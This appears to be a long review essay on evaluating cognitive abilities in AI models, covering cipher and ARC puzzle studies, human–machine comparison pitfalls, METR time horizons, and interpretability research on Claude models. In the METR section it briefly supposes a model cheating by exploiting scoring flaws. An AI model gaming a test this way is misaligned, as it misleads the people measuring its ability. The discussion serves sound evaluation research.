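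Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was less probable. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), describes the same test on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. o1 decoded 92 per cent of the messages correctly when the answers were most probable and 47 per cent when they were least probable. Answer probability also affected o1 in three other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, and swapping certain words with the words before them. o1 generally wrote more before answering when the answer was improbable, another sign that these cases were harder for it.

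o1 often did better than earlier LLMs, so training for reasoning seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. But o1 is now two years old, and its percentages are history. A newer model that writes a short program to decode the message would presumably show no effect at all, even if the effect persisted whenever it worked without the program.

The cipher result is evidence against the hypothesis that GPT-4 and o1 simply apply the rule. It is weaker evidence that they are unlike people, because people also read what they expect to read. Someone who decodes the first few letters of a sentence and guesses the rest would get the deer wrong too. McCoy and colleagues' explanation still deserves more weight than most explanations of LLM errors, because they predicted the errors from how the models were trained instead of explaining mistakes they had already seen.

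### Asking for the rule behind an answer

Another way to investigate how a test-taker reached a score is to ask for its reasoning. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC, each based on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked three LLMs to produce the final grid and state the rule they had applied. They compared the results with data from an earlier study in which people had solved the same puzzles.

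They then sorted the rules by hand into three categories: intended, unintended but still consistent with the examples, and wrong. To check that the categories were workable, four of the researchers independently sorted 192 rules, and their mean agreement was κ = 0.70.

The last three columns below give shares of the correct grids. They leave out people's unclear and missing rules.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule |
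|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| People | 73% | 91% | 4% | 5% |

o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour of a row. The LLMs received each colour as a number, and Claude's rule was to list the numbers that occur least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it has nothing to do with being in the middle.

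The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. About 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids were unclear, missing or impossible to classify. If all of those grids came from unintended rules, people's figure would drop from 91 to 74 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than it looks. People also saw the grids as coloured pictures, so they could not be distracted by the numbers that stand for colours.

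We might also doubt that a stated rule reveals how a model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong. This is reassuring, because if a model made up a plausible rule afterwards, its wrong grids often wouldn't follow from that rule. However, when the researchers ran some puzzles three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases, so the models don't seem to interpret each puzzle in one consistent way.

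o3 and people also had different strengths, despite their nearly equal totals. On puzzles about cleaning up a messy grid, people scored 89 per cent and o3 scored 47 per cent. On counting puzzles, o3 scored 80 per cent and people scored 61 per cent. Part of this difference may come from the effort of writing out the answer, because cleaning up requires the solver to reproduce most of a large grid, while the answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row.

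When the LLMs had to work from pictures, their scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced 29 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. For Gemini the figures were 6 and 24 per cent. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, so they failed some puzzles even though they had found the rule.

### Testing whether a model can use its rule

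If a model relies on the digits that stand for colours, replacing them should lower its accuracy. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the original ARC puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. In two runs its accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent and from 81 to 67 per cent. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so GPT-5.2 was depending on the digits in some way. Beger and colleagues suspect both that it used their numerical order and that it had seen many more grids made of digits during training. Replacing each digit with a different digit would help to separate these explanations, because it would change the order but keep the grids familiar.

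*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can do other things with the same rule. It must write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work back from a final grid to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles. These three and two other models passed all five extra tests on a puzzle 21 to 58 per cent of the time, which is 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. On 50 new puzzles, they did so only 1 to 8 per cent of the time.

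Part of this drop is arithmetic. A solver that passes each test 85 per cent of the time, with its failures falling at random, will pass all five only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). Beger, Yi and Mitchell report a baseline of this kind alongside their results. They also found that models often contradicted their own rule after stating it correctly, which is harder to explain by chance. But there is no human score for the five tests. For the new puzzles, the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could produce the correct final grid. People also make mistakes when repairing or inverting a pattern, so the results show that these models' grasp of a rule is patchy, but not that it is worse than people's.

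Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested for patchy performance by generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and giving them to models whose weights anyone can download. The highest average accuracy was 63 per cent, but even the best model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model with 63 per cent accuracy failed at random, it would solve all ten grids in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. So the models seem to have a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for many others. The researchers also looked inside the models and found that the models group puzzles more by operations, such as recolouring or removing objects, than by the concepts the designers had in mind.

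### A model trained to choose as people do

If human-like errors are a sign of a human-like mechanism, developers might aim for error consistency by training a model to make such errors. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did something close to this with Centaur, an LLM that they trained further to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, using a large collection of results called Psych-101. They described Centaur in *Nature* in 2025 and present it as a model of human cognition.

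*Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes that description, arguing that Centaur models behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. The same training would probably work on any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could appear equivalent if we compare only their outputs. Block made this point long ago, and Binz and colleagues can't answer it if their results show only that Centaur's outputs match people's.

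As critics rightly say, predicting human choices isn't the same as explaining them. Training a model on those choices also weakens the evidence that shared errors normally provide. Two pupils who make the same odd mistake probably think alike if they have never met, but the mistake shows much less if one has studied the other's exercise book. Geirhos and colleagues similarly wanted models to do well on measures that developers had not trained them for.

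But matching behaviour doesn't show that Centaur lacks a human-like mechanism either. It might have developed one because that was an efficient way to predict people. To find out from behaviour, a tester would have to give Centaur tasks very different from the experiments it learned from. For example, someone who hears 200 digits once can usually repeat only the first few. If Centaur has learned something like human memory, it should predict that failure however long the list is. If it has only learned to continue records of experiments, it might repeat all 200, since the list is in the text.

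### Finding the items that matter

As the digits illustrate, behaviour can separate two hypotheses about a system's kind when they predict different behaviour on some item and the test includes that item. For the row 3, 5, 8, the intended rule for finding the middle colour and Claude's rule both give 5. For the row 5, 3, 8, the intended rule gives 3 and Claude's still gives 5. We learn more from one row like the second than from a thousand rows in ascending order, because a solver using Claude's rule would get all thousand right.

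Irrelevant details can also expose errors. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a solver that uses every number might subtract the 5 and answer 185. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such details.

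Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn this kind of experiment from psychologists who study babies and animals. She set out six principles in a keynote at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and published them in AI Magazine in 2026. She says researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, test rival explanations with control experiments, vary the test items, look for mechanisms, distinguish competence from performance, and study failures, including those of their own hypotheses. She thinks the control experiments may matter most and that AI researchers largely neglect them.

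Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected his trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans could perform without the trainer, and a study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answer, and questioners whose faces Hans couldn't see. Hans failed in both cases. He had been watching people's faces for signs that he should stop tapping. Until then, everyone had given him tests that a horse could pass either by calculating or by reading faces.

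In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human cognitive mechanisms. The experiments with CNNs, ciphers and colour numbers support her view for the systems and tasks involved. Each rules out a particular hypothesis, such as that o1 decodes messages purely by rule, but leaves many others possible. An LLM that doesn't use the intended rule might use any of several others, and a human-like explanation that fails on ciphers might still be correct for other tasks.

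Testers also cannot include an item to rule out an explanation that nobody has proposed. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and then reached for the helper. The researchers took this as a preference for kindness and ran several controls. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes, and found that babies' choices followed the bouncing. The first group disputed this, and when 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment in 2024, they found no significant preference for the helper. The second group could imagine that a baby might enjoy watching something bounce, but it is much harder to guess which features of a test might influence a system that learned from more text than anyone could read.

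## How test conditions and human yardsticks change the result

Because babies have poor control of their hands, psychologists tested whether they know that unsupported objects fall without requiring them to handle anything. They put on puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Someone who only watched babies play might conclude that they lack this knowledge, because they drop their toys without seeming to worry about them falling.

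Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that machines deserve the same care, because a system can have a competence that it fails to show in a test. He also describes a case in which a more accommodating test confirmed the failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence itself.

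### Giving people and machines the same limits

Human eyes blur fine detail, while a picture classifier receives every pixel. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph with changes too slight for people to notice, and many took this as proof that such systems process pictures quite differently from us. Firestone reports that Elsayed and colleagues (2018) put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, then altered a picture of a cat until the classifiers labelled it a dog. The changes now had to survive the blurring, and the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.

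Machines also have limits that people don't. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list, whereas a person can say it's a pattern. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) made people choose from the same kind of list, with options such as "bagel" and "starfish", people picked the classifier's label more often than chance would predict. Agreement above chance can still be slight, so the result explains some of the strange answers but doesn't show that people and classifiers see the patterns alike.

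A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and machines on different material. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but if the patch gets slightly smaller, they suddenly can't. Classifiers got gradually worse as the same patches shrank, so researchers concluded that only people rely on distinct features. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues (2020) used patches chosen by testing a classifier, its accuracy also dropped suddenly. The classifier and the people still needed different patches, but this difference is smaller than the one first reported.

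One difference remained after all these checks. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine CNNs on puzzles made of simple shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone points out that sharper eyesight didn't explain the gap, that people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and that ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. This is good evidence that those networks lacked the ability to judge sameness, though the networks are now eight years old.

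### When the question hides the ability

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) applies Firestone's distinction to LLMs. It describes two forms of anthropocentric bias, which means holding a non-human system to human standards without a reason to think those standards apply. "Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that an LLM must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, a feature of the test that affects the score but isn't what the tester wants to measure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is the refusal to count an ability as genuine because the LLM doesn't do the task as people do.

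Researchers who test LLMs often suspect that a model with a good score lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf observe that these researchers hardly ever consider that a competent model might score badly.

Their first example of an auxiliary factor comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. To test whether an LLM is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better English, 1 or 2. She can also test this without asking a question. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, so she can calculate the probability it assigns to each whole sentence and check whether the grammatical one is more probable.

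Hu and Frank often got better results by comparing the probabilities a model gave two sentences than by asking it which one was grammatical, and asking hid ability most in smaller models. The question requires the model to follow an instruction, compare two sentences and answer with a number. A four-year-old who speaks good English might fail at that too. If small models struggle more with the question itself, a test that relies on such questions will exaggerate how much more grammar the large models know.

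However, the probabilities show only that the model distinguishes the two sentences. They don't show that it could find the mistake in an essay, which a teacher would expect of someone who knows grammar. Someone who wants to use the model as a proofreader should test it by asking it the question directly.

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. In "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are hungry", for example, "feeds" has to agree with "boy" and "are" with "dogs", despite the words in between. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given the sentences without any introduction. When Lampinen (2023), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even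 on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

The result reversed the original conclusion about who was better, but it doesn't show that the models process grammar as people do. It does fit the wider evidence reviewed in *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), which suggests that language models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from text.

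These experiments used models that are now at least two years old, and a current model is unlikely to fail a question whose answers are 1 and 2. In newer work, models are often held back by a limit on how much reasoning they can write out before answering. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who found that a model did better on hard mathematics and science problems when it could write more first.

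Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can do extra work without writing anything, by repeatedly revising its internal state. In one problem, someone putting glow sticks into jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in the missing word. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of revision, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who stopped it early would have underestimated it. On a related point, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) criticises the field for assuming that LLMs must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them on benchmarks meant for humans.

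Millière and Rathkopf also describe an obstacle inside the model. A small network learning to add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, can develop a general method while it still has memorised answers from earlier in training. Until the network discards those answers, they interfere with the method, so it gets new sums wrong and no change to the question would reveal that it has the method.

### Comparing machines with an idealised person

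A comparison can also be unfair because it overrates humans. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for defining an ability by how humans show it and then exaggerating how well humans do. He takes the idea from research on animals. In some studies comparing apes with children, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers behind a plastic screen. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance didn't depend on that kind of support.

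Buckner applies this to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep. Buckner therefore thinks it might be fair to count those ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples rather than one.

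This narrows the gap more for learning to recognise objects than for other kinds of learning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on over 100 million games, while Buckner estimates that its human opponent, Lee Sedol, has played at most 50,000 in his life. Even if Lee had replayed every game in his head a hundred times, AlphaGo would have had twenty times as much practice. So AlphaGo learned more slowly than a person, but that doesn't make it worse at Go.

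Buckner is more persuasive about critics who say that neural networks don't do "real" learning. Some of them say a real learner must be able to justify what it has learned with formal definitions, as a student does when proving a theorem. This standard is too strict, because it implies that children don't really learn to walk.

Mechanistic chauvinism is a different kind of unfair standard, which concerns a system's method rather than its level of performance. Millière and Rathkopf imagine an LLM that has learned a general procedure for addition different from the human one. They say it can add, because what matters is whether its procedure works on new sums. The preprint of their paper contrasts it with an LLM that only looks up memorised sums in a table and fails on any others.

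A tester can accept or reject a strange method according to whether it still works when the inputs change. Claude's rule for finding the middle colour in a row was to return the second-smallest number, which fails when the numbers are out of order. We can reject the rule for that reason, whether or not a person would have used it. A calculator's method is at least as strange to us, but we can accept it because it works on every sum that fits on the display.

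Millière and Rathkopf argue that human cognition is a sensible place to start looking, but not the right standard for judging LLMs. If the definition of an ability includes facts about how humans carry it out, LLMs lack the ability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. This is their reply to the possible objection that human cognition is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language, and LLMs learned from human text.

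### How much help is too much

Testers who applied the argument from auxiliary factors without limit could excuse any failure. The horse Clever Hans got his answers from his questioners' faces, but a generous tester might have said that hiding the faces put him at an unfair disadvantage.

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to separate the ability being tested from the other demands of the test. If ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that LLMs matched or beat the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then rearranged the alphabet, and the LLMs did worse, which suggested that they had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that LLMs did this badly unless they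 could run a computer program.

People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so the counting may hinder them less. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. Letting the LLM run a program seems fair if the LLM writes the program itself, because it must first work out that the last letter moves two places. If the tester supplies a program that already contains the rule, a correct answer doesn't show whether the LLM can reason by analogy.

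For Millière and Rathkopf, an auxiliary demand must lower the score and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Counting is independent of analogy but not of arithmetic, so help with counting can be fair in a test of analogy but not in a test of arithmetic. The tester therefore has to define the ability before deciding what help to give. Millière and Rathkopf also propose a causal criterion, which is whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from some other part. Applying it usually requires looking inside the model.

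Testers can also check whether help improves performance on tasks it didn't cover. Lampinen's few examples probably didn't teach the models grammar from scratch, especially since the models succeeded on deeper nesting than people had been tested on. Retraining is harder to defend because it changes the network. Firestone mentions that CNNs switched from relying on texture to relying on shape after Geirhos and colleagues (2019) trained them on pictures with misleading textures. He concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but the experiment shows only that CNNs can learn to rely on shape, not that the original ones already could.

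Another useful control would be to give the same help to a system that clearly lacks the ability. If that system also succeeds, the success is probably due to the help.

The same problem arises whenever testers score an LLM agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as an LLM plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened. Suppose a test puts an agent in unfamiliar environments it has to explore, and the same model scores 60 per cent with a standard harness and 95 per cent with one its developer designed to manage context, the information the model has in view as it works.

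The lower score would be fairer for comparisons with other companies' models, as long as the standard harness didn't favour any company's model. The higher score might be a better guide to what the model can do in practice. People exploring a new environment remember what they have already tried, and software that keeps this information available to a model is like the student's pen and paper. But if the software also worked out which information mattered, it would be solving part of the problem for the model. Running other companies' models with equally good context management would help to show how much of the higher score is due to the model. Under the definition that van Duijn and colleagues use, the two scores come from two different agents.

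### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses people as a yardstick in another way. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes.

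METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, h is the horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The horizon becomes very sensitive to the success rate when a model succeeds on most of the available tasks. Suppose that β is 1 and the longest tasks take people 16 hours. A model that succeeds on half of those tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. If it succeeds on 75 per cent of them, its horizon is 48 hours, and at 90 per cent it is 144 hours. The last two figures are far longer than any task in the test, so they hold only if the curve continues in the same way beyond 16 hours.

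The horizon also depends on how testers score runs in which a model cheats. Suppose a model completes 50 per cent of the 16-hour tasks honestly and cheats on another 40 per cent. In the same simple case, its horizon is 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and 144 hours if it counts as success. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring has shown some skill, perhaps a lot. But METR's human times are for doing the task properly, so they don't measure the difficulty of what the model did. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of the ability METR set out to measure, although it may be too low if the model could have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

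Even without cheating, measuring difficulty in human hours works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. This is a reasonable assumption when the time reflects how many separate things could go wrong, as in a long programming job. The assumption fails when people are slow for reasons that don't apply to a machine. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand might take half an hour, but a computer does it almost instantly. Other tasks are quick for people but hard for machines. People can see in about a second whether two shapes are the same, but CNNs could not learn to do this from a million examples.

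The horizon is a single number, so it also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is good at. Two models could both have a ten-hour horizon even if one was good at long, repetitive jobs and the other at short problems that people find baffling. The scale excludes tasks that nobody can complete, because there is no human time to record.

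## Evidence from inside the models

Even a careful behavioural test can miss a difference in method that nobody has thought to look for. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière argues that there are hard limits to what behaviour can reveal about intelligence. He wants researchers to stop pursuing high scores and find out how AI systems produce them.

### What a score leaves open

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes this case with tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical test, someone puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, someone else moves it, and a child has to say where the first person will look. Kosinski (2023) found that GPT-3, an early LLM, did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023) then made small changes to the stories, and performance fell sharply.

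Ullman's changes were themselves a good behavioural test. But Millière and Buckner, following Ullman, think that even a model that coped with every change might not have a theory of mind. A test designed for people measures an ability only if we are right about how people reach their answers. A child who passes probably imagines what the other person has seen, while an LLM might combine patterns from similar stories in its training data. Millière and Buckner call a system's inputs and outputs "insufficient evidence" about the mechanism that connects them.

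*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one whose signals travel along a chain in one direction. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give each output with the same probability, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials.

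He and colleagues designed those two networks to match, but differences also arise without design. They trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the running answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The difference is modest, since three units might do the same job as two less compactly.

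Looking inside a network can also mislead, because a researcher may find information in its activity that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing large letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Millière and Buckner therefore favour interventions, in which the researcher changes one part of the network and checks whether the output changes.

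### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small LLM that Anthropic released in 2024. A single artificial neuron in an LLM often does several unrelated jobs, which makes its activity hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a more readable model to imitate much of Haiku's computation. This second model has 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers can trace how the active features influence one another and draw a diagram of the steps from a question to its answer. The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about how Haiku works.

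For the sum 36 + 59, the diagram shows two main paths:

- The first path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The second path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the one nearest to 92 is 95. Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would give the same answer.

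Haiku has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have, but its method for longer sums isn't the one schools teach. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to Haiku having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, which come from people who carry the 1.

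The correct answer doesn't show which method Haiku used, because carrying also gives 95. Haiku's description doesn't show it either, and checking the description against the answer wouldn't expose the mistake in it, since the two agree. This weakens the evidence from the rules that models produced for Beger and colleagues' puzzles. However, some of those rules also matched wrong answers, which is harder to explain as textbook recitation.

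People also describe themselves inaccurately, so an inaccurate self-description is not a sign of a non-human mind. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention "choice blindness" in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In choice blindness experiments, people choose one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and many explain why they preferred the one they were handed. People also don't always carry when they add. For example, someone adding 36 and 59 in her head may well start with 36 + 60.

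Haiku's errors might eventually have revealed its method. If it works as simply as the two paths suggest, an estimate of 88 would lead to the answer 85. A pupil who forgets to carry also gets 85, so one such mistake wouldn't distinguish them. But forgetting to carry makes answers ten too low, and only in sums that require carrying, while bad estimates should also produce answers that are ten too high and affect sums like 32 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. A tester who hadn't seen the diagram would probably not look for this pattern.

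Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by intervening on Haiku itself. They found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when Haiku completes some academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and Haiku seems to predict the year partly by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if this feature supplies the last digit.

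The same team also suppressed features while Haiku worked on the original sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given a last digit of 2. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports the idea of separate paths, but the account of the last digit is incomplete.

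### A workspace like ours?

Later work at Anthropic found a larger-scale similarity between models and people. The similarity concerns global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously, for example to recognise faces or keep us upright. We become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can access. We can then talk about it and reason with it.

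In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. They call small combinations of these patterns the "J-space". They selected the patterns solely by whether the model could put them into words, then tested whether they also served the other functions of a workspace.

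In one test, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for "spider" was active inside the model. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time.

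The theory also predicts that routine processing does not need the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
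| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed the model's statements about the language and its inferences from it, but the model kept writing Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space patterns more generally, the model could still judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero.

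Gurnee and colleagues also report structural similarities to the human workspace. The J-space patterns behave like a workspace only in the middle layers, and about 25 are active at a time. They connect to other parts of the model more broadly than other patterns do. Neuroscientists expect information to enter the human workspace abruptly, an effect they call ignition. When the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network the activity jumped to one country or the other. They measured this jump without the J-space patterns, so it can't be an artefact of them.

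The link between the J-space and what the model can report is a less impressive finding because it is partly built into the definition. The researchers also tested whether many processes can use the same content, a human-like property of a workspace, by swapping, say, France for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Anthropic was also studying its own model, although it invited outside commentaries. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the results on another model.

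Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences between the model and the brain. The human workspace holds three or four items, while the J-space holds 25 patterns, though further analysis suggested that these express only about six distinct ideas. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of activity, which are largely absent from the model. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Gurnee and colleagues add that the model has no clearly separate specialised systems of the kind the human workspace is supposed to connect.

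The evidence is stronger for a similarity in what the workspace does than in how it is built. It doesn't settle whether the model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

The likeness also depends on how closely we look. When the researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in that order, which is the order in which a pupil would work them out. But the model might still have added 4 and 17 by a method like Haiku's. The question of whether a model has the same kind of mechanism as a person therefore has no single answer until someone specifies which steps must match.

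### Does a different mechanism matter?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, whatever machinery carries out that role. Dehaene and Naccache reason this way when they call details such as dedicated neurons "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. A functionalist can say the same about intelligence. If Haiku adds as reliably as a pupil, its unusual method doesn't count against it, and Millière and Rathkopf would agree.

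Functionalists can consider how a system works inside as well as how it behaves. Dehaene and Naccache care whether the model has a workspace, but not what the model is made of. A functionalist can also deny that Block's look-up machine is intelligent, because nothing inside it carries out reasoning.

The functionalist reply seems right to me when two methods succeed on all the same tasks. But a limited test may miss tasks on which only one succeeds, and there the difference in mechanism is also a difference in ability. Estimating 36 + 59 to within 5 is easy. Estimating the sum of two twelve-digit numbers that closely would require getting about eleven digits right. A system with only Haiku's two paths would probably fail at this, while carrying works for numbers of any length.

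### How much these methods reveal

Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried. They published the successes, and even those diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their examples are good evidence that Haiku sometimes uses a particular mechanism, but not that the mechanism is typical.

Interventions can also push a model into unusual states. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues made Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, but they had to activate the relevant features six times as strongly as an ordinary request for a synonym does. The output shows what those features can do, which may differ from what they normally do.

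Even the boundaries of a mechanism depend partly on the researcher's choices. He and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest set of parts that passes a test. They copy the activity of those parts from one input into the network's processing of another, and count a success if the output changes to match the first input. The parts pass if they succeed more often than a chosen threshold. They applied this test to five language models that differed only in their random starting point. Every model's circuit had two parts at one threshold, but at 95 per cent some had two and others had three.

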